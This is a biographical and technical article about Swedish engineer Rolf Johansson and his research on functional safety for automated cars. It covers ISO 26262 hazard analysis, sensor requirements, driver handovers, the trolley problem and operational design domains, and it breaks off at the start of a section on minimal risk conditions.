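# Rolf Johansson: research on the functional safety of automated cars in Sweden

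## Career, collaborators and work on standards

Rolf Johansson is a Swedish engineer who specialises in functional safety, which for cars means the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions of the electrical and electronic systems. He began in the 1990s by studying how radiation disturbs computer chips, then moved on to the design of vehicle electronics. From the mid-2010s he worked mostly on self-driving cars, especially on what a manufacturer would have to show to establish that one was safe enough. He wrote most of that later work with colleagues from Swedish institutes and vehicle companies.

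In a modern car, much of the driver's control passes through software. A faulty sensor or a mistake in the code can make the car act when nobody asked it to, and the worst faults may be too rare to show up in testing. Engineers therefore also argue for a car's safety by listing the dangerous ways in which a function can go wrong, setting a requirement for each, and collecting evidence that the design meets it. If they miss a danger, no requirement covers it, however carefully they have dealt with the others. Much of Johansson's work on automated cars concerns this problem.

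### Functional safety and ISO 26262

*A Business Model for selling components with safety certificates*, by Bergenhem, Skarin and Wenger, traces standards for this kind of argument to industrial disasters such as those at Seveso in 1976 and Bhopal in 1984. The first international functional safety standard, IEC 61508, came out in 1998. The car industry's version, ISO 26262, followed in 2011, with a second edition in 2018.

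The hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) comes early in the ISO 26262 process. If a fault makes a car brake hard when the road ahead is clear, that malfunction is the hazard. Its danger depends on the situation, so analysts pair it with one, such as driving at full speed on a motorway with another car close behind, and rate the pair. Severity is how badly a rear-end collision at that speed could injure people, and exposure is how often the car is in such a situation. Controllability is the chance that the people involved, here chiefly the driver behind, can still prevent the crash.

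In *The Quantitative Risk Norm*, Warg, Johansson and colleagues (2020) explain how the ratings fit together. The worse the injury, the lower the acceptable accident frequency. Low exposure and good controllability make the accident rarer. If the risk is still too high, the electronics must reduce it to an acceptable level, and the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), a grade from A to D, expresses how rigorously they must do so. High speed and a following driver with little time to react would raise the grade, while the same fault in an empty car park might not need one.

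The analysts then write a safety goal, a top-level requirement on the whole vehicle function. In this example, the goal might be that the car must not brake hard without a valid request, and it would carry the strictest ASIL produced by any of the situations. Engineers later break the goal down into requirements on sensors, computers and brakes. Because this work depends on the set of safety goals being complete, ISO 26262 requires a separate argument that it is, and a review of that argument by people with the highest degree of independence the standard defines.

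An automated driving system (ADS) does all of the driving for extended periods. In most of the work described here, there is no human on standby. The system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions it is designed for, such as road type, weather and speed. Its safety case is the structured argument, supported by evidence, that it is safe enough.

The braking example assumes a human driver, so the exposure rating can come from statistics about how people use their cars. An ADS, however, sets the speed and the distance to the car in front, so its design partly determines how often it ends up in a dangerous situation. This creates a problem in the first step of the procedure, and most of Johansson's later papers start from that problem.

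### From radiation faults to vehicle architecture

Johansson has a master's degree in engineering physics from Lund University and a doctorate in computer engineering from Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, according to the biographical note printed with the trade article *The Hazard Identification under Autonomous Drive* (Johansson, 2015). His doctorate dates from 1997, with the thesis *Multiple-Bit Errors in Computer Systems*, according to *Rolf Johansson 0002*, his entry in the computer science bibliography dblp.

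Johansson's thesis grew out of work published in three papers in 1994. A charged particle that passes through a chip can flip a stored bit (a single event upset) or send a brief false pulse through the circuitry. Johansson wrote one paper with Johan Karlsson and others about deliberately exposing hardware to heavy-ion radiation to test whether its fault-handling mechanisms work. Another joint paper dealt with the probability that a circuit latches a false pulse, storing it as if it were a real value. Johansson wrote the third alone, about how upsets turn into errors. Errors in several bits at once are harder to detect than single ones, because a simple parity check catches one wrong bit but misses two.

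dblp lists nothing by him between the thesis and 2007. According to the 2015 note, he had more than 20 years' experience of critical embedded systems, the computers built into machines, in several industries before he joined the research institute SP in 2010. The note lists no employers for that period. Taken literally, the figure would mean he started in 1990 or earlier, so the writer may have been counting up to 2015.

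There is too little evidence to fill this gap with a job at Saab Ericsson Space in Gothenburg. A Rolf Johansson worked there, but dblp treats him as a different person. The only links between the two are the name and the fact that a space company would have good reason to hire a specialist in radiation faults. The control engineer Rolf Johansson at Lund University is a third person, although the safety researcher also has a degree from Lund.

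By January 2008 Johansson was working in Gothenburg in the automotive networking unit of Mentor Graphics, a maker of design software for electronics. *Developing Automotive Products Using the EAST-ADL2, an AUTOSAR Compliant Architecture Description Language* (Cuenot, Frey and colleagues, 2008) gives this affiliation for him. EAST-ADL is a language for modelling a car's electronics on several levels. The top level describes the vehicle's features. The levels below it describe abstract functions, and then a design that divides the work between software and hardware such as sensors, wiring and control units. The language leaves the software implementation to AUTOSAR, the industry's standard software platform.

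Such a model is meant to keep all the engineering information in one structure, so that an engineer can trace a requirement from the whole vehicle down to the software that meets it. The model can also describe how components fail and how an error in one spreads to others. Cuenot and colleagues were already building in support for the safety case and integrity levels of ISO 26262 three years before the standard was published. Johansson continued this work for some years. In 2010, for example, he and a large group of co-authors, led by Yiannis Papadopoulos, wrote about allocating safety integrity levels automatically.

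### SP, safety assessment and the ISO working group

In 2010 Johansson joined SP Technical Research Institute of Sweden as a researcher and accredited safety assessor. Bergenhem and colleagues use the nickname "good guy" for a safety specialist who helps a supplier develop a product and may correct its faults, and "bad guy" for the outside assessor who judges the result. The assessor may point out a gap in the safety case but must not help to close it, because that would mean judging their own work. Accreditation means that another body has examined the assessor's competence and impartiality.

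Bergenhem and colleagues took their scheme of roles partly from a 2014 work by Johansson. They propose that a supplier of, for example, a software component should have an accredited assessor review its confidential safety documents, and then show customers only a certificate and a safety manual. This would give customers an independent verdict without revealing the supplier's design secrets. They concede that a car maker may not trust the assessor and may still want to see the confidential material. Johansson's own years as an assessor probably explain why his papers on automated driving focus so much on what an outsider could check.

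SP's researchers also worked on vehicles that cooperate by radio, and Johansson took part in KARYON, a project with papers in 2012 and 2013. A car that relies on radio messages to drive close behind another is in danger when the messages stop or come late. KARYON addressed this with a "safety kernel", a small trusted component that keeps the rest of the system within safe limits. The page *Rolf Johansson* in Chalmers' publication database lists two KARYON papers next to the 1997 thesis, which is good evidence that the chip researcher and the vehicle researcher are the same man. In 2013 he and Andreas Söderberg wrote about safety contracts, which state what a software component guarantees and under which assumptions. In 2014 he, Carl Bergenhem and Erik Coelingh published measurements of radio quality in a platoon, a line of vehicles driving close together.

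According to the 2015 note, Johansson had been involved in the Swedish working group for ISO 26262. The note doesn't give his role or dates, so it doesn't show whether he shaped any particular part of the standard. Before the fifth International Conference on ISO 26262, Automotive IQ interviewed him and Ibrahim Habli, a computer scientist at the University of York, for *Implementing ISO 26262 and the move towards autonomous driving*. They were asked how companies were applying the standard and what automated driving would change.

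### FUSE, ESPLANADE and the co-authors

Much of Johansson's research on automated cars belongs to ESPLANADE, a Swedish project that ran from January 2017 to March 2020. According to the final report, *ESPLANADE* (Warg, 2020), the project took most of its research questions from an earlier one, FUSE (functional safety and evolvable architectures for autonomy). ESPLANADE's funding came through FFI, a programme in which the Swedish state and the vehicle industry share the cost of research.

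ESPLANADE had eleven partners. The research institute RISE coordinated it, and KTH, the technical university in Stockholm, took part. The partners from the vehicle industry were Volvo Cars, Volvo Technology (the research arm of the truck maker Volvo), the software company Zenuity, and the suppliers Aptiv and Veoneer. The other four partners were Comentor, Qamcom, Semcon and Systemite.

The partners wanted to develop methods of analysis, not build a self-driving vehicle. According to Warg, proving such a vehicle safe requires proving that it behaves safely whenever it is in charge, even in traffic situations that nobody identified beforehand. It also requires proving that it is always clear to both the driver and the system which of them is in charge, even if the driver makes a reasonable mistake. One of the project's test cases was a truck that a human drives out of a terminal and hands over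 to the automated driving system (ADS) on the highway. When the truck is about to leave its operational design domain (ODD), the system tries to hand the driving back, and if nobody takes over, it brakes to a stop in its lane.

Out of this came five areas of work:

- what a vehicle and its driver have to agree on, above all in a handover
- how to carry out a HARA for an ADS
- how to distribute driving decisions over the vehicle's electronics
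- how to set requirements on sensors that overlap only in part, so that one cannot fully stand in for another
- how to check that many detailed requirements add up to the safety goal above them

The project produced 18 papers, two of them still unpublished when Warg wrote the report. Johansson is an author of eight, as many as Warg, on topics including sensors, handovers, the ODD and numerical limits on accidents. Warg reports that the main advances came late, which left less time than planned to try them out with prototype tools, and that the project did not fully answer the sensor question. The results are best read as proposals worked through on examples. Warg says only that some of them could be relevant to standards.

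Fredrik Warg, who coordinated the project, is a senior researcher at RISE and received his doctorate from Chalmers in 2006. He and Johansson published together on hazard analysis in 2016, and later on sensors, the ODD and updating safety cases as software changes. Warg was also first author of the 2020 paper on the risk norm. His RISE staff profile lists his own work on automotive safety standards, but not Johansson's. Martin Skoglund, a RISE engineer in Borås, wrote with Johansson on software testing and verification in 2013 and 2014, and later co-authored the risk norm paper.

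Jonas Nilsson co-wrote some of Johansson's most pointed papers. Johansson and Nilsson (2016) argued that a car's perception system should meet each safety requirement at all four ASILs at once. In another paper, they discussed the trolley problem, which asks whom a car should hit when it cannot avoid everyone. Johansson, Nilsson and Larsson (2017) analysed the handover of control in *Safe transitions between driver and automated driving system*. The published abstracts do not give Nilsson's employer.

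Magnus Gyllenhammar worked at Zenuity. Volvo Cars' *Joachim de Verdier*, a profile of a manager who had worked there, describes the company as a joint venture between Volvo Cars and Veoneer for assisted and autonomous driving software. Gyllenhammar was first author of the project's main paper on the ODD, with Johansson second, and also contributed to the risk norm.

### After SP

It is unclear who employed Johansson during most of ESPLANADE. SP became part of RISE in a 2017 merger, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website on vehicle regulation. If he was still at SP then, he would have become a RISE employee, but his dblp entry lists only SP and a later company, without dates. The catalogue entry for Johansson, Andersson and Dernevik (2018), *Enabling Tomorrow's Road Vehicles by Service-Oriented Platform Patterns*, a paper on the software architecture of cars, gives no affiliations. His part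 in ESPLANADE does not settle the matter, since people could evidently write for the project without working for a partner, as the risk norm paper shows. He left SP between September 2015, the date of the biographical note, and June 2020, and may have had another job in between.

In June 2020, when Warg and colleagues presented the risk norm, Johansson worked in Gothenburg for Autonomous Intelligent Driving, a self-driving subsidiary of Audi based in Munich. That month the subsidiary became part of Argo AI, an American company backed by Ford and Volkswagen. Argo closed in 2022. Whether Johansson moved there is unknown, and his dblp publication list stops in 2020.

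Johansson is very probably the Rolf Johansson of Astus, a company in Mölndal, just south of Gothenburg, who co-wrote *DevOps Safety* (Cassel, Beckman and colleagues, 2024). The paper does not identify him further, but Anders Cassel had written with Johansson on sensors in 2017, and another co-author, Martin Törngren, had worked with him on EAST-ADL a decade before that. DevOps is the practice of releasing software in small, frequent updates and learning from how each one performs in use. Cassel and colleagues warn that if companies just add today's safety methods to it, lead times will run to many months at best and years at worst. They want a safety case that software can largely regenerate for each release, with fresh testing only of the components that a change affects. The subject also fits, since Johansson and Warg had taken up the same problem in 2019. The project behind the 2024 paper,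 which KTH's *TADDO2* describes, runs until May 2027 and has Astus among its partners.

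## Deriving safety requirements for automated driving

From October 2013 to September 2016, Johansson managed FUSE, the predecessor of ESPLANADE. According to *FUSE*, the project page published by the Swedish traffic safety research centre SAFER, existing standards had considered automated driving only to a limited extent, and nobody knew where the limits of ISO 26262 lay. The researchers wanted to modify the standard's method. They kept its steps, from hazards to safety goals to requirements on components and sensors, and looked for places where it relied on a driver.

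*FUSE*, a summary the project's members wrote for Vinnova, the state agency funding them, describes the results as preliminary. The members validated the results in "realistic examples".

### Broad hazards and detailed ones

In a car with a human driver, engineers can describe each electronic function narrowly. If an emergency braking function fails to detect an obstacle, the driver is still responsible for stopping, so the failure can be acceptable. An automated driving system (ADS) has no such backup, so its safety goals must cover everything that could go wrong while it drives. Engineers can show that the goals are complete most easily by describing the hazards so broadly that nothing is left out.

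Johansson (2015), in *The Importance of Active Choices in Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment*, pointed out that a broad hazard has to be given the ASIL of its worst case. "The car brakes without reason", for example, covers both a light touch of the brakes and an emergency stop on a motorway. If the emergency stop calls for a strict ASIL, every component that can trigger any braking has to meet it. Johansson saw this as an example of an old trade-off in design verification, in which engineers who analyse less have to allow larger margins.

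He recommended explicit failure models, which specify in the hazard how the function fails and by how much. For example, analysts could split unwanted braking into mild and hard braking and give each its own ASIL. The designers might then build one small, very reliable component that blocks hard braking unless there is a valid request, and develop the rest to a lower ASIL. Johansson considered this especially important for automated cars, where many safety goals may affect a large part of the electronics. His text is a position paper that supports the recommendation by argument. A manufacturer's savings would depend on whether its design can keep mild failures separate from severe ones.

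More detail also makes the analysis longer, because every extra distinction of weather, speed or road multiplies the number of hazardous events (the standard's term for a hazard paired with a situation). In *Efficient Identification of Safety Goals in the Automotive E/E Domain*, Johansson (2016) called it a paradox that general descriptions make the analysis too conservative while specific ones produce an almost infinite list. He proposed shortening the list with a set of rules that analysts use to compare two events at a time and find out whether one makes the other redundant.

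*Defining Autonomous Functions Using Iterative Hazard Analysis and Requirements Refinement* (Warg, Gassilewski et al., 2016), which Johansson co-wrote, gives the example of brakes failing while another vehicle is in the way. This event has ASIL D, and so does the same failure in bright light. Because the second event is a special case of the first, a safety goal for the first covers both, and analysts can delete the second. They would have to keep it if it had a higher ASIL. The rules can also help reviewers spot gaps between the listed events, but somebody still has to think of the relevant situations.

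### Redefining the function along the way

Warg, Gassilewski and colleagues made these rules part of a larger procedure. Under ISO 26262, engineers define a function before they look for its hazards. For an automated car that order is risky, because the analysts may examine only the dangers of the function as first imagined. In the new procedure, the hazard analysis produces both the final definition and the safety goals. The researchers applied the procedure to an emergency braking function for obstacles that appear too suddenly for the car to have planned for them.

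They began with short statements of what a user would want. The car should not run into crossing animals, vehicles that make unexpected manoeuvres, or children on tricycles. Analysts then use two classification trees to widen the search.

The situation tree branches into the physical environment, the surroundings and the vehicle, then into aspects such as light, road type and speed, and finally into properties such as "dark" or "rural road". Analysts build a situation by picking properties. If they pick automatic driving, a highway and an animal but leave out the weather, the situation applies to any weather. The properties under one aspect should exclude each other and together cover every possibility, so that analysts can see which combinations they have not considered.

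The hazard tree contains foreseeable misuse by people and failures of the car's controls, such as loss of braking. It also contains mistakes in tactical decisions, the driving choices a car makes seconds ahead, such as its speed, distance or lane. One such mistake is a decision that does not match what the sensors can currently detect. The tree includes tactical mistakes because avoiding them may be the only way to prevent an accident.

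Analysts then pair situations with hazards and rate each pair. They generally assume the worst rating for controllability, since no driver is ready to step in. For each hazardous event, they can make the function handle it, split it into more precise events, or restrict the function so that the event no longer matters. The table shows the five events of the first round and what was done with each.

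| Situation during automated driving | Hazard | First ASIL | What the authors did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal on a highway or rural road | The system does not detect it | A | Narrowed the event to land animals of 20 kg or more |
| Tricycle in the way | The system does not detect it | B | Limited the function to highways, which removed the ASIL |
| Other vehicle in the way | Loss of braking | D | Kept the event, for highways only |
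| Other vehicle in the way, in bright light | Loss of braking | D | Found it redundant, because the row above covers it |
| Stationary object at high speed | Human and system disagree about who is driving | A | Added stationary objects to the function |

A bird or a rabbit is hard to detect but unlikely to endanger the people in the car, so the authors separated out the heavier animals. Hitting a heavier animal is rarer and more harmful, so analysts have to rate this new event afresh. Tricycles are extremely unlikely on a highway, so their exposure rating fell to zero and the tricycle event no longer had an ASIL. The car is no better at detecting tricycles, so its safety now depends on the function being used only on highways. The authors wanted the user manual to state such limits.

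The analysts repeat the whole procedure with the revised function, adding new branches to the trees as they learn more. They stop when the events and requirements are stable, they have used each property in the trees or explained why it is irrelevant, and it is clear which events the function must handle.

The result is only as complete as the trees. The authors acknowledged that a tree is unlikely to be perfect and expected engineers to keep extending it. Their simplified example covers far fewer situations than a real braking function would, and they thought a real one would probably need software tools to keep the analysis consistent. The example shows how the procedure works, but it cannot show whether analysts who follow it overlook fewer dangers.

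Four years later Warg and colleagues, again including Johansson, concluded that the method did not effectively solve the problem of completeness, and that hazards at the tactical level were difficult to define. The hazard tree suggests one reason. Engineers can describe a loss of braking without knowing anything about the traffic, but a tactical decision that does not match the sensors becomes dangerous at a speed that depends on the weather, the road and what is around the next bend. Warg and colleagues thought iterative methods might still be feasible for a simple system, such as an unmanned protective vehicle that Stolte and colleagues analysed in 2017, but would not scale well to more advanced ones. They turned instead to numerical limits on accidents.

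### From safety goals to components

Even a complete set of safety goals is of little use if meeting the detailed requirements below it does not guarantee those goals. For example, one goal might be that a car driving at 50 km/h must not hit pedestrians. Engineers might require the camera to detect a pedestrian from 20 metres away and the brakes to slow the car at 8 m/s². Braking takes about 12 metres, but if the computers need 0.7 seconds to process the image and send the command, the car travels nearly 10 metres before it starts to slow down. It hits the pedestrian even though the camera and the brakes both met their requirements, because nobody wrote a requirement for the delay.

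Bergenhem, Johansson and colleagues (2015), in *How to Reach Complete Safety Requirement Refinement for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe this kind of problem as a semantic gap, a difference in meaning between two descriptions of the same system. A safety goal is about pedestrians and collisions, while a component requirement may be about milliseconds and brake pressure. They expected the gap to grow with automated driving because it is more complex and its task is partly implicit. They recommended refining the requirements in more and smaller steps, and amending ISO 26262 to prescribe the new levels. In the example, engineers might divide the 20 metres between processing and braking before writing requirements for the components, which would make the missing delay much easier to notice.

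ISO 26262 requires engineers to verify each refinement and recommends reviews and safety analyses for doing so, but according to Warg, the standard gives no further guidance on how to handle the semantic gap. ESPLANADE's researchers wanted to break the argument into pieces simple enough for a domain expert to review, so they used safety contracts, which pair guarantees with assumptions. Johansson and Söderberg had written about these contracts in 2013.

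The contract for the brakes in the example might guarantee a deceleration of 8 m/s² on the assumption that the road is dry. Engineers who want to use the brakes in a car that also drives in the rain can see from the contract that the guarantee does not hold in those conditions. Software can do part of this matching. A contract can also cover faults. In one of Warg's examples, a component guarantees that a single wrong bit in its input will not cause a failure at its output. That contract would not cover the multiple-bit errors in Johansson's thesis.

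Contracts let a supplier develop a component without knowing which vehicle it will go into, and deliver it with its own part of the safety case. The car maker then has to check that the assumptions hold in the actual vehicle. Warg concedes that contracts do not close the semantic gap by themselves. Engineers can only compare assumptions that somebody has written down, so if the brake supplier forgot about wet roads, the contracts could match and the car would still be unsafe. The project illustrated the idea with a simple contract for an automated driving function, and left the search for an efficient, easy-to-use notation to later research.

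In 2019 Warg, Johansson and two colleagues applied the same approach to cars that receive frequent software updates. If each component has its own contracts and its own part of the safety case, engineers can replace one component without redoing the whole safety case, as long as the new version is still compatible with the rest of the system. The researchers also wanted assessors to work alongside the developers, and data from cars in use to guide later changes to the safety case.

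### What the sensors must guarantee

A car's perception system consists of cameras, radars and other sensors, and the software that interprets their signals. It is especially hard to say what this system can guarantee, because no test can include every object in every kind of light.

Johansson and Nilsson (2016), in *The Need for an Environment Perception Block to Address all ASIL Levels Simultaneously*, argued that engineers should preferably write every safety requirement on perception four times, once for each ASIL. An example with invented numbers can show why. An automated car is driving along a country road at dusk at 80 km/h, and its perception system must not overestimate how far the road ahead is clear. The stricter the ASIL, the shorter the distance the system can guarantee: 130 metres at ASIL A, 90 at B, 60 at C and 40 at D.

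Hitting a person at 80 km/h would probably kill them, so suppose the choice of speed has to rely on the ASIL D distance. If the car needs half a second to react and then brakes at 6 m/s², it takes about 52 metres to stop, which is too far. It has to slow to about 68 km/h so that it can stop in just under 40 metres. The car may also need to decide when to start slowing gently for a possible queue further ahead. A mistake in that decision would lead to firmer braking later and, at worst, a minor injury, so the 130 metres at ASIL A might be good enough.

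A perception system with requirements at only one ASIL could not support both decisions. With only ASIL D requirements, the car would have no usable information beyond 40 metres, and with only ASIL A requirements, it could not justify driving at any speed where a mistake might kill someone. With requirements at all four levels, each tactical decision can use the information that is reliable enough for its possible consequences. This argument is about how to write requirements, and a manufacturer would still have to find evidence for each of the four guarantees, which would be hardest for ASIL D.

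In *A Strategy for Assessing Safe Use of Sensors in Autonomous Road Vehicles* (2017), Johansson, Alissa and colleagues examined how to show that sensors are good enough. They argued that an ADS can slow down or keep a greater distance when its sensors are less capable, whereas a driver assistance function has to cope with whatever speed the human driver chooses.

The authors therefore proposed a design strategy in which the sensors determine their own capability and the tactical decisions compensate for any shortfall. For example, a camera could see only 30 metres ahead in fog, rather than 130, as long as it recognised this limit so that the car could slow down. Engineers would no longer need to prove that the sensors see well enough in every scenario, but they would need strong evidence that the sensors do not overestimate their capability. Such evidence may be easier to obtain for fog,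 which affects the whole image, than for an unusual object that the software overlooks on a clear day.

Most designs combine several sensors, which makes it harder to divide the requirements. ISO 26262 allows engineers to split a strict requirement between redundant components, each with a lower ASIL. The usual method assumes that each component can fully replace the other, but a camera and a radar detect partly different things. Cassel, Bergenhem and colleagues call this incomplete redundancy in *On Perception Safety Requirements and Multi Sensor Systems for Automated Driving Systems* (2020). They propose making each sensor responsible for part of the information, with contracts that adapt to the environment and operating conditions.

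By 2020 Warg and colleagues doubted that ASILs were precise enough for such designs. If two sensors each miss a pedestrian once in 1,000 encounters, and their failures are independent, both will miss the same pedestrian only once in a million. Yet each sensor alone may be too unreliable to meet any ASIL, so the pair might get a lower rating under the standard's rules than its combined reliability justifies. The rules can also be too lenient. Engineers may divide a safety goal with ASIL A among thousands of software elements, each of which inherits ASIL A, even though thousands of small risks can add up to a large one. Warg and colleagues suggested calculating with failure frequencies instead. The calculation for the two sensors is valid only if they fail independently, but thick fog could blind a camera and a laser scanner at once.

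## Keeping the car within what it can handle

In several of Johansson's papers, the car estimates what it can currently handle and drives so that it seldom meets anything beyond that. For example, it slows down in fog because its camera sees less. Johansson and Nilsson applied this idea to a question from moral philosophy in 2016.

### The trolley problem

In the best-known trolley case, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Around 2015 the press began to ask similar questions about self-driving cars, such as whether a car that cannot stop for five people on the road should swerve and kill one person on the pavement.

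Researchers surveyed millions of people about such choices in the Moral Machine experiment. The answers differed between countries, for example on whether to spare the young before the old, as Nyholm (2023) recounts in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*. The same team found that people wanted other people's cars to minimise total harm, but their own car to protect its occupants.

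Johansson and Nilsson (2016), in *Disarming the Trolley Problem*, argued against the common view that this dilemma stands in the way of self-driving cars. They started from ordinary safety engineering, in which designers must make a dangerous event rare enough, but not impossible. A dilemma arises when a surprise leaves the car unable to avoid everyone. The car should therefore estimate, as it drives, how well it could handle a surprise, and adjust its tactical decisions accordingly. There will still be some surprises it cannot handle. Engineers limit the risk from those as they would for any other safety goal, and the remaining risk of a dilemma is then as low as the risk people already accept from a car's other electronic functions.

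Suppose a car is driving at 50 km/h past a row of parked vans, and a pedestrian could step out 12 metres ahead. The car needs half a second to react and can then brake at 8 m/s², so it takes 19 metres to stop. It would hit the pedestrian at about 38 km/h, unless it swerved into the path of an oncoming cyclist. At 37 km/h it can stop within the 12 metres, which avoids the dilemma. On a wet road, where it can brake at only 5 m/s², it has to slow to 31 km/h.

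If a pedestrian stepped out 5 metres ahead, a car could stop in time only if it were driving no faster than about 20 km/h, even on a dry road. If designers had to allow for every such case, the car would have to drive very slowly through town. Under Johansson and Nilsson's argument, they can choose a higher speed as long as the cases in which the car couldn't stop in time are rare enough.

The general approach was older. In *A Safety Argument Fragment Towards Safe Deployment of Performant Automated Driving Systems*, Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and Törngren (2025) trace it to a 2008 paper by Wardziński, who wanted autonomous vehicles to adapt their tactical decisions to their awareness of the situation. They also say that reliably estimating what the perception system, the sensors and the vehicle can do is an open research problem. This gap is serious because the car bases its speed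 on those estimates.

### Do rare dilemmas still need an answer?

Some philosophers would object even if the estimates were perfect. Nyholm and Smids, in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars* (2016), point out that collisions are sometimes unavoidable, so somebody has to program the car for them. In one case from this debate, a heavy truck suddenly veers into the path of a self-driving car with five passengers. The car can stay in its lane, and all five will die, or it can swerve onto the pavement and kill an elderly pedestrian. Careful driving helps much less here than with the parked vans, because most of the danger comes from the truck.

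Events that are rare for one car may be fairly common across a country. If a car met a dilemma once in a billion kilometres, and the country's cars drove 100 billion kilometres a year, they would meet 100 dilemmas a year (both figures are invented). A limit on how often people may die does not determine who should die in those 100 cases.

The best reply Johansson and Nilsson could give is that the car does need a rule for these cases, but the rule can be simple and need not rank people. Lawlor (2021) defends such a rule in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*. He argues that the car should brake and stay in its lane, swerving only if this puts nobody else at risk. He imagines seven adults waiting to cross a road. One runs across the car's lane in time, five follow too late and are still in its path, and one stays on the pavement. Lawlor thinks the car should brake but stay in its lane, even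 though it is heading towards the five. If cars swerved to save the larger number, people who ran into the road could cause the death of someone who had judged the traffic correctly.

He also wants pavements and crossings to remain places where people can rely on cars not to hit them. His rule has a practical advantage too, since a car can hardly detect whether a person stepped into the road carelessly or was blown there by the wind. In the truck case, the rule would protect the pedestrian rather than the five passengers, which many buyers may not like.

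With a rule like this, the car would not have to compare victims, as Johansson and Nilsson promise in their paper's subtitle. But its designers would still have made a moral choice, which Lawlor defends with the methods of the trolley debate. Johansson and Nilsson give a good reason to put most of the effort into making dilemmas rare, but they do not show that the remaining ones need no answer.

Their approach also makes some ethical decisions part of everyday driving. A philosopher who worked with car engineers at Stanford argued in a World Economic Forum essay (2018) that ordinary situations, such as approaching a crosswalk, raise harder and broader moral questions than the extreme cases. Slowing to 37 km/h beside the vans protects pedestrians but delays everyone on the road, and choosing 37 over 20 leaves some pedestrians at risk.

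Braking for a pedestrian can also endanger the people in the car behind. Gyllenhammar, de Campos and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Precautionary Safety for Automated Driving Systems*, simulated this conflict with a jaywalking pedestrian ahead and another vehicle following. Their method limits the car's driving decisions based on its abilities, the surrounding conditions, and statistics on how often other people act unexpectedly. It then compares the expected harm with numerical limits on accidents, injuries and deaths. In the simulations, setting limits for several levels of injury made the driving safer. The study turns the 2016 argument into a calculation engineers can make, but the team has so far demonstrated it on only a few kinds of collision.

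### Handing over control

Many automated cars will have a human driver for part of the trip. Warg divides the safety of such a car into three problems: driving by the system, driving by the human, and the transition between them. A Level 4 system cannot depend on the driver to respond to a request for help, so it has to keep the car safe until someone has actually taken over.

*Safe Transitions Between a Driver and an Automated Driving System* (Johansson, Nilsson and Larsson, 2017) analyses three hazards of transferring control between the driver and the system. In mode confusion, the two disagree about who is driving, and in the worst case neither is. In an unfair transition, one of them has to take control without being ready and able to drive, for example if the system switches itself off while the driver is asleep. In the third hazard, called stuck in transition, one of them leaves the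 handover unfinished for so long that the driving suffers.

The analysis starts with a proposed protocol, a fixed order of steps for transferring control between the driver and the system. In a hypothetical car with a control lever, the system unlocks the lever and lights up a message when it is ready to drive. The driver pushes the lever to "automatic", a sensor registers the new position, and the system takes over and locks the lever again.

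Analysts then write this out as a sequence of signals and actions between the driver and the system, varying the time between them. The driver might push the lever just after the system has withdrawn its offer. Wherever the driver's belief about how far the handover has got could differ from the state recorded in the system, analysts trace the consequences in a cause-consequence diagram. For each step that could fail, they draw a fault tree, which traces the failure back to the component faults and human errors that could cause it. For example, the driver might let go of the wheel too early because a faulty sensor registered a movement that never happened, or because the driver pushed the lever only halfway. Finally, analysts rate the risk and, if it is too high, change the design of the controls and displays.

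In the example that Johansson and colleagues analysed, it was enough to place safety requirements on the sensor and lock of one control, with none on visual feedback such as displays. With the lever, this may work because the lock prevents a handover before the system is ready, and the sensor reliably records what the driver has done. If the lever is the only way to transfer control, a broken display may mislead the driver but cannot cause a transfer by itself. Manufacturers would probably welcome this result, since a very reliable lock is easier to build than a very reliable screen with all its software.

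The result depends on how many mistakes analysts assume the driver might make, and Johansson and colleagues designed the method to work with one, two or several. Analysts who assume one mistake might check that nothing bad happens if the driver bumps the lever by accident. If they assume two, they would also have to consider a driver who then fails to notice that the lever has moved. A different protocol, or a more pessimistic view of drivers, could bring the display back into the safety requirements.

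In *Who's in charge?*, Novakazi and Mikael Johansson (of Chalmers) studied drivers of a vehicle with both a Level 2 mode, which the human must supervise constantly, and a Level 4 mode. The drivers had trouble telling whether they or the system had control. A lever that reliably separates human from automated driving would not solve this problem if the driver mistook one automated mode for the other. The protocol for a car with several modes would have to include each of them.

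### Four ways to stay inside the ODD

An ADS must also detect when to start a handover. Its operational design domain (ODD) makes the safety case manageable, because engineers need evidence only for the conditions inside it. But that evidence is of little use once the car leaves those conditions. *Towards an Operational Design Domain That Supports the Safety Argumentation* (Gyllenhammar, Johansson and colleagues, 2020) therefore proposed a way to define the ODD together with strategies for staying inside it.

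Engineers start from use cases, which describe what people want the vehicle to do, such as driving a truck along a highway between two terminals. They then list the operating conditions that each use case involves. Some are internal to the system and its user, such as the top speed or the time a driver needs to take back control, and engineers can estimate these from usage statistics. Others are external, such as weather and traffic, and engineers have to model them from data. If the data are representative, engineers can argue that the model is complete enough.

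The operational design domain (ODD) must include every condition that the use case requires. Excluding rain would simplify the safety case, but a truck that cannot drive in rain would be of little use in Gothenburg, where it rains often. Because the ODD has the same structure as the use cases, engineers can reuse parts of it for new use cases and extend the system in later releases.

The table shows the four strategies for staying inside the ODD. The speed limit is an example from Warg's report, and the other examples are illustrations.

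| Strategy | Example | What the safety case has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Build the limit into the function | The system never drives faster than 60 km/h | The speed limiter works |
| Check the condition before taking control | The system refuses a trip if the forecast includes snow | The forecast is reliable for the whole trip |
| Define the condition in advance | The system drives only on approved roads on a stored map | The map is correct and up to date |
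| Measure the condition while driving | Sensors watch for fog | The sensors detect it early enough |

A car that measures conditions while driving may need to detect a change far ahead. Suppose a car is travelling on a motorway at 90 km/h and its ODD excludes dense fog. If it gives the driver ten seconds to take over, it travels 250 metres in that time. If nobody responds and it brakes gently at 2 m/s², it needs another 156 metres to stop. It therefore has to detect the fog from just over 400 metres away to stop before reaching the fog. If its sensors can detect fog from only 200 metres away, it has to brake harder, give the driver less time, or slow down whenever fog is likely.

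### Where to stop when the trip cannot continue

If the driver does not take over, the ADS has to bring the vehicle into a minimal risk condition (MRC). *Minimal risk condition* (2023), from the British standards body BSI, defines this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a collision when a trip cannot continue. The reason may be a mechanical breakdown, an ADS failure, a departure from the ODD, or a driver who does not respond.

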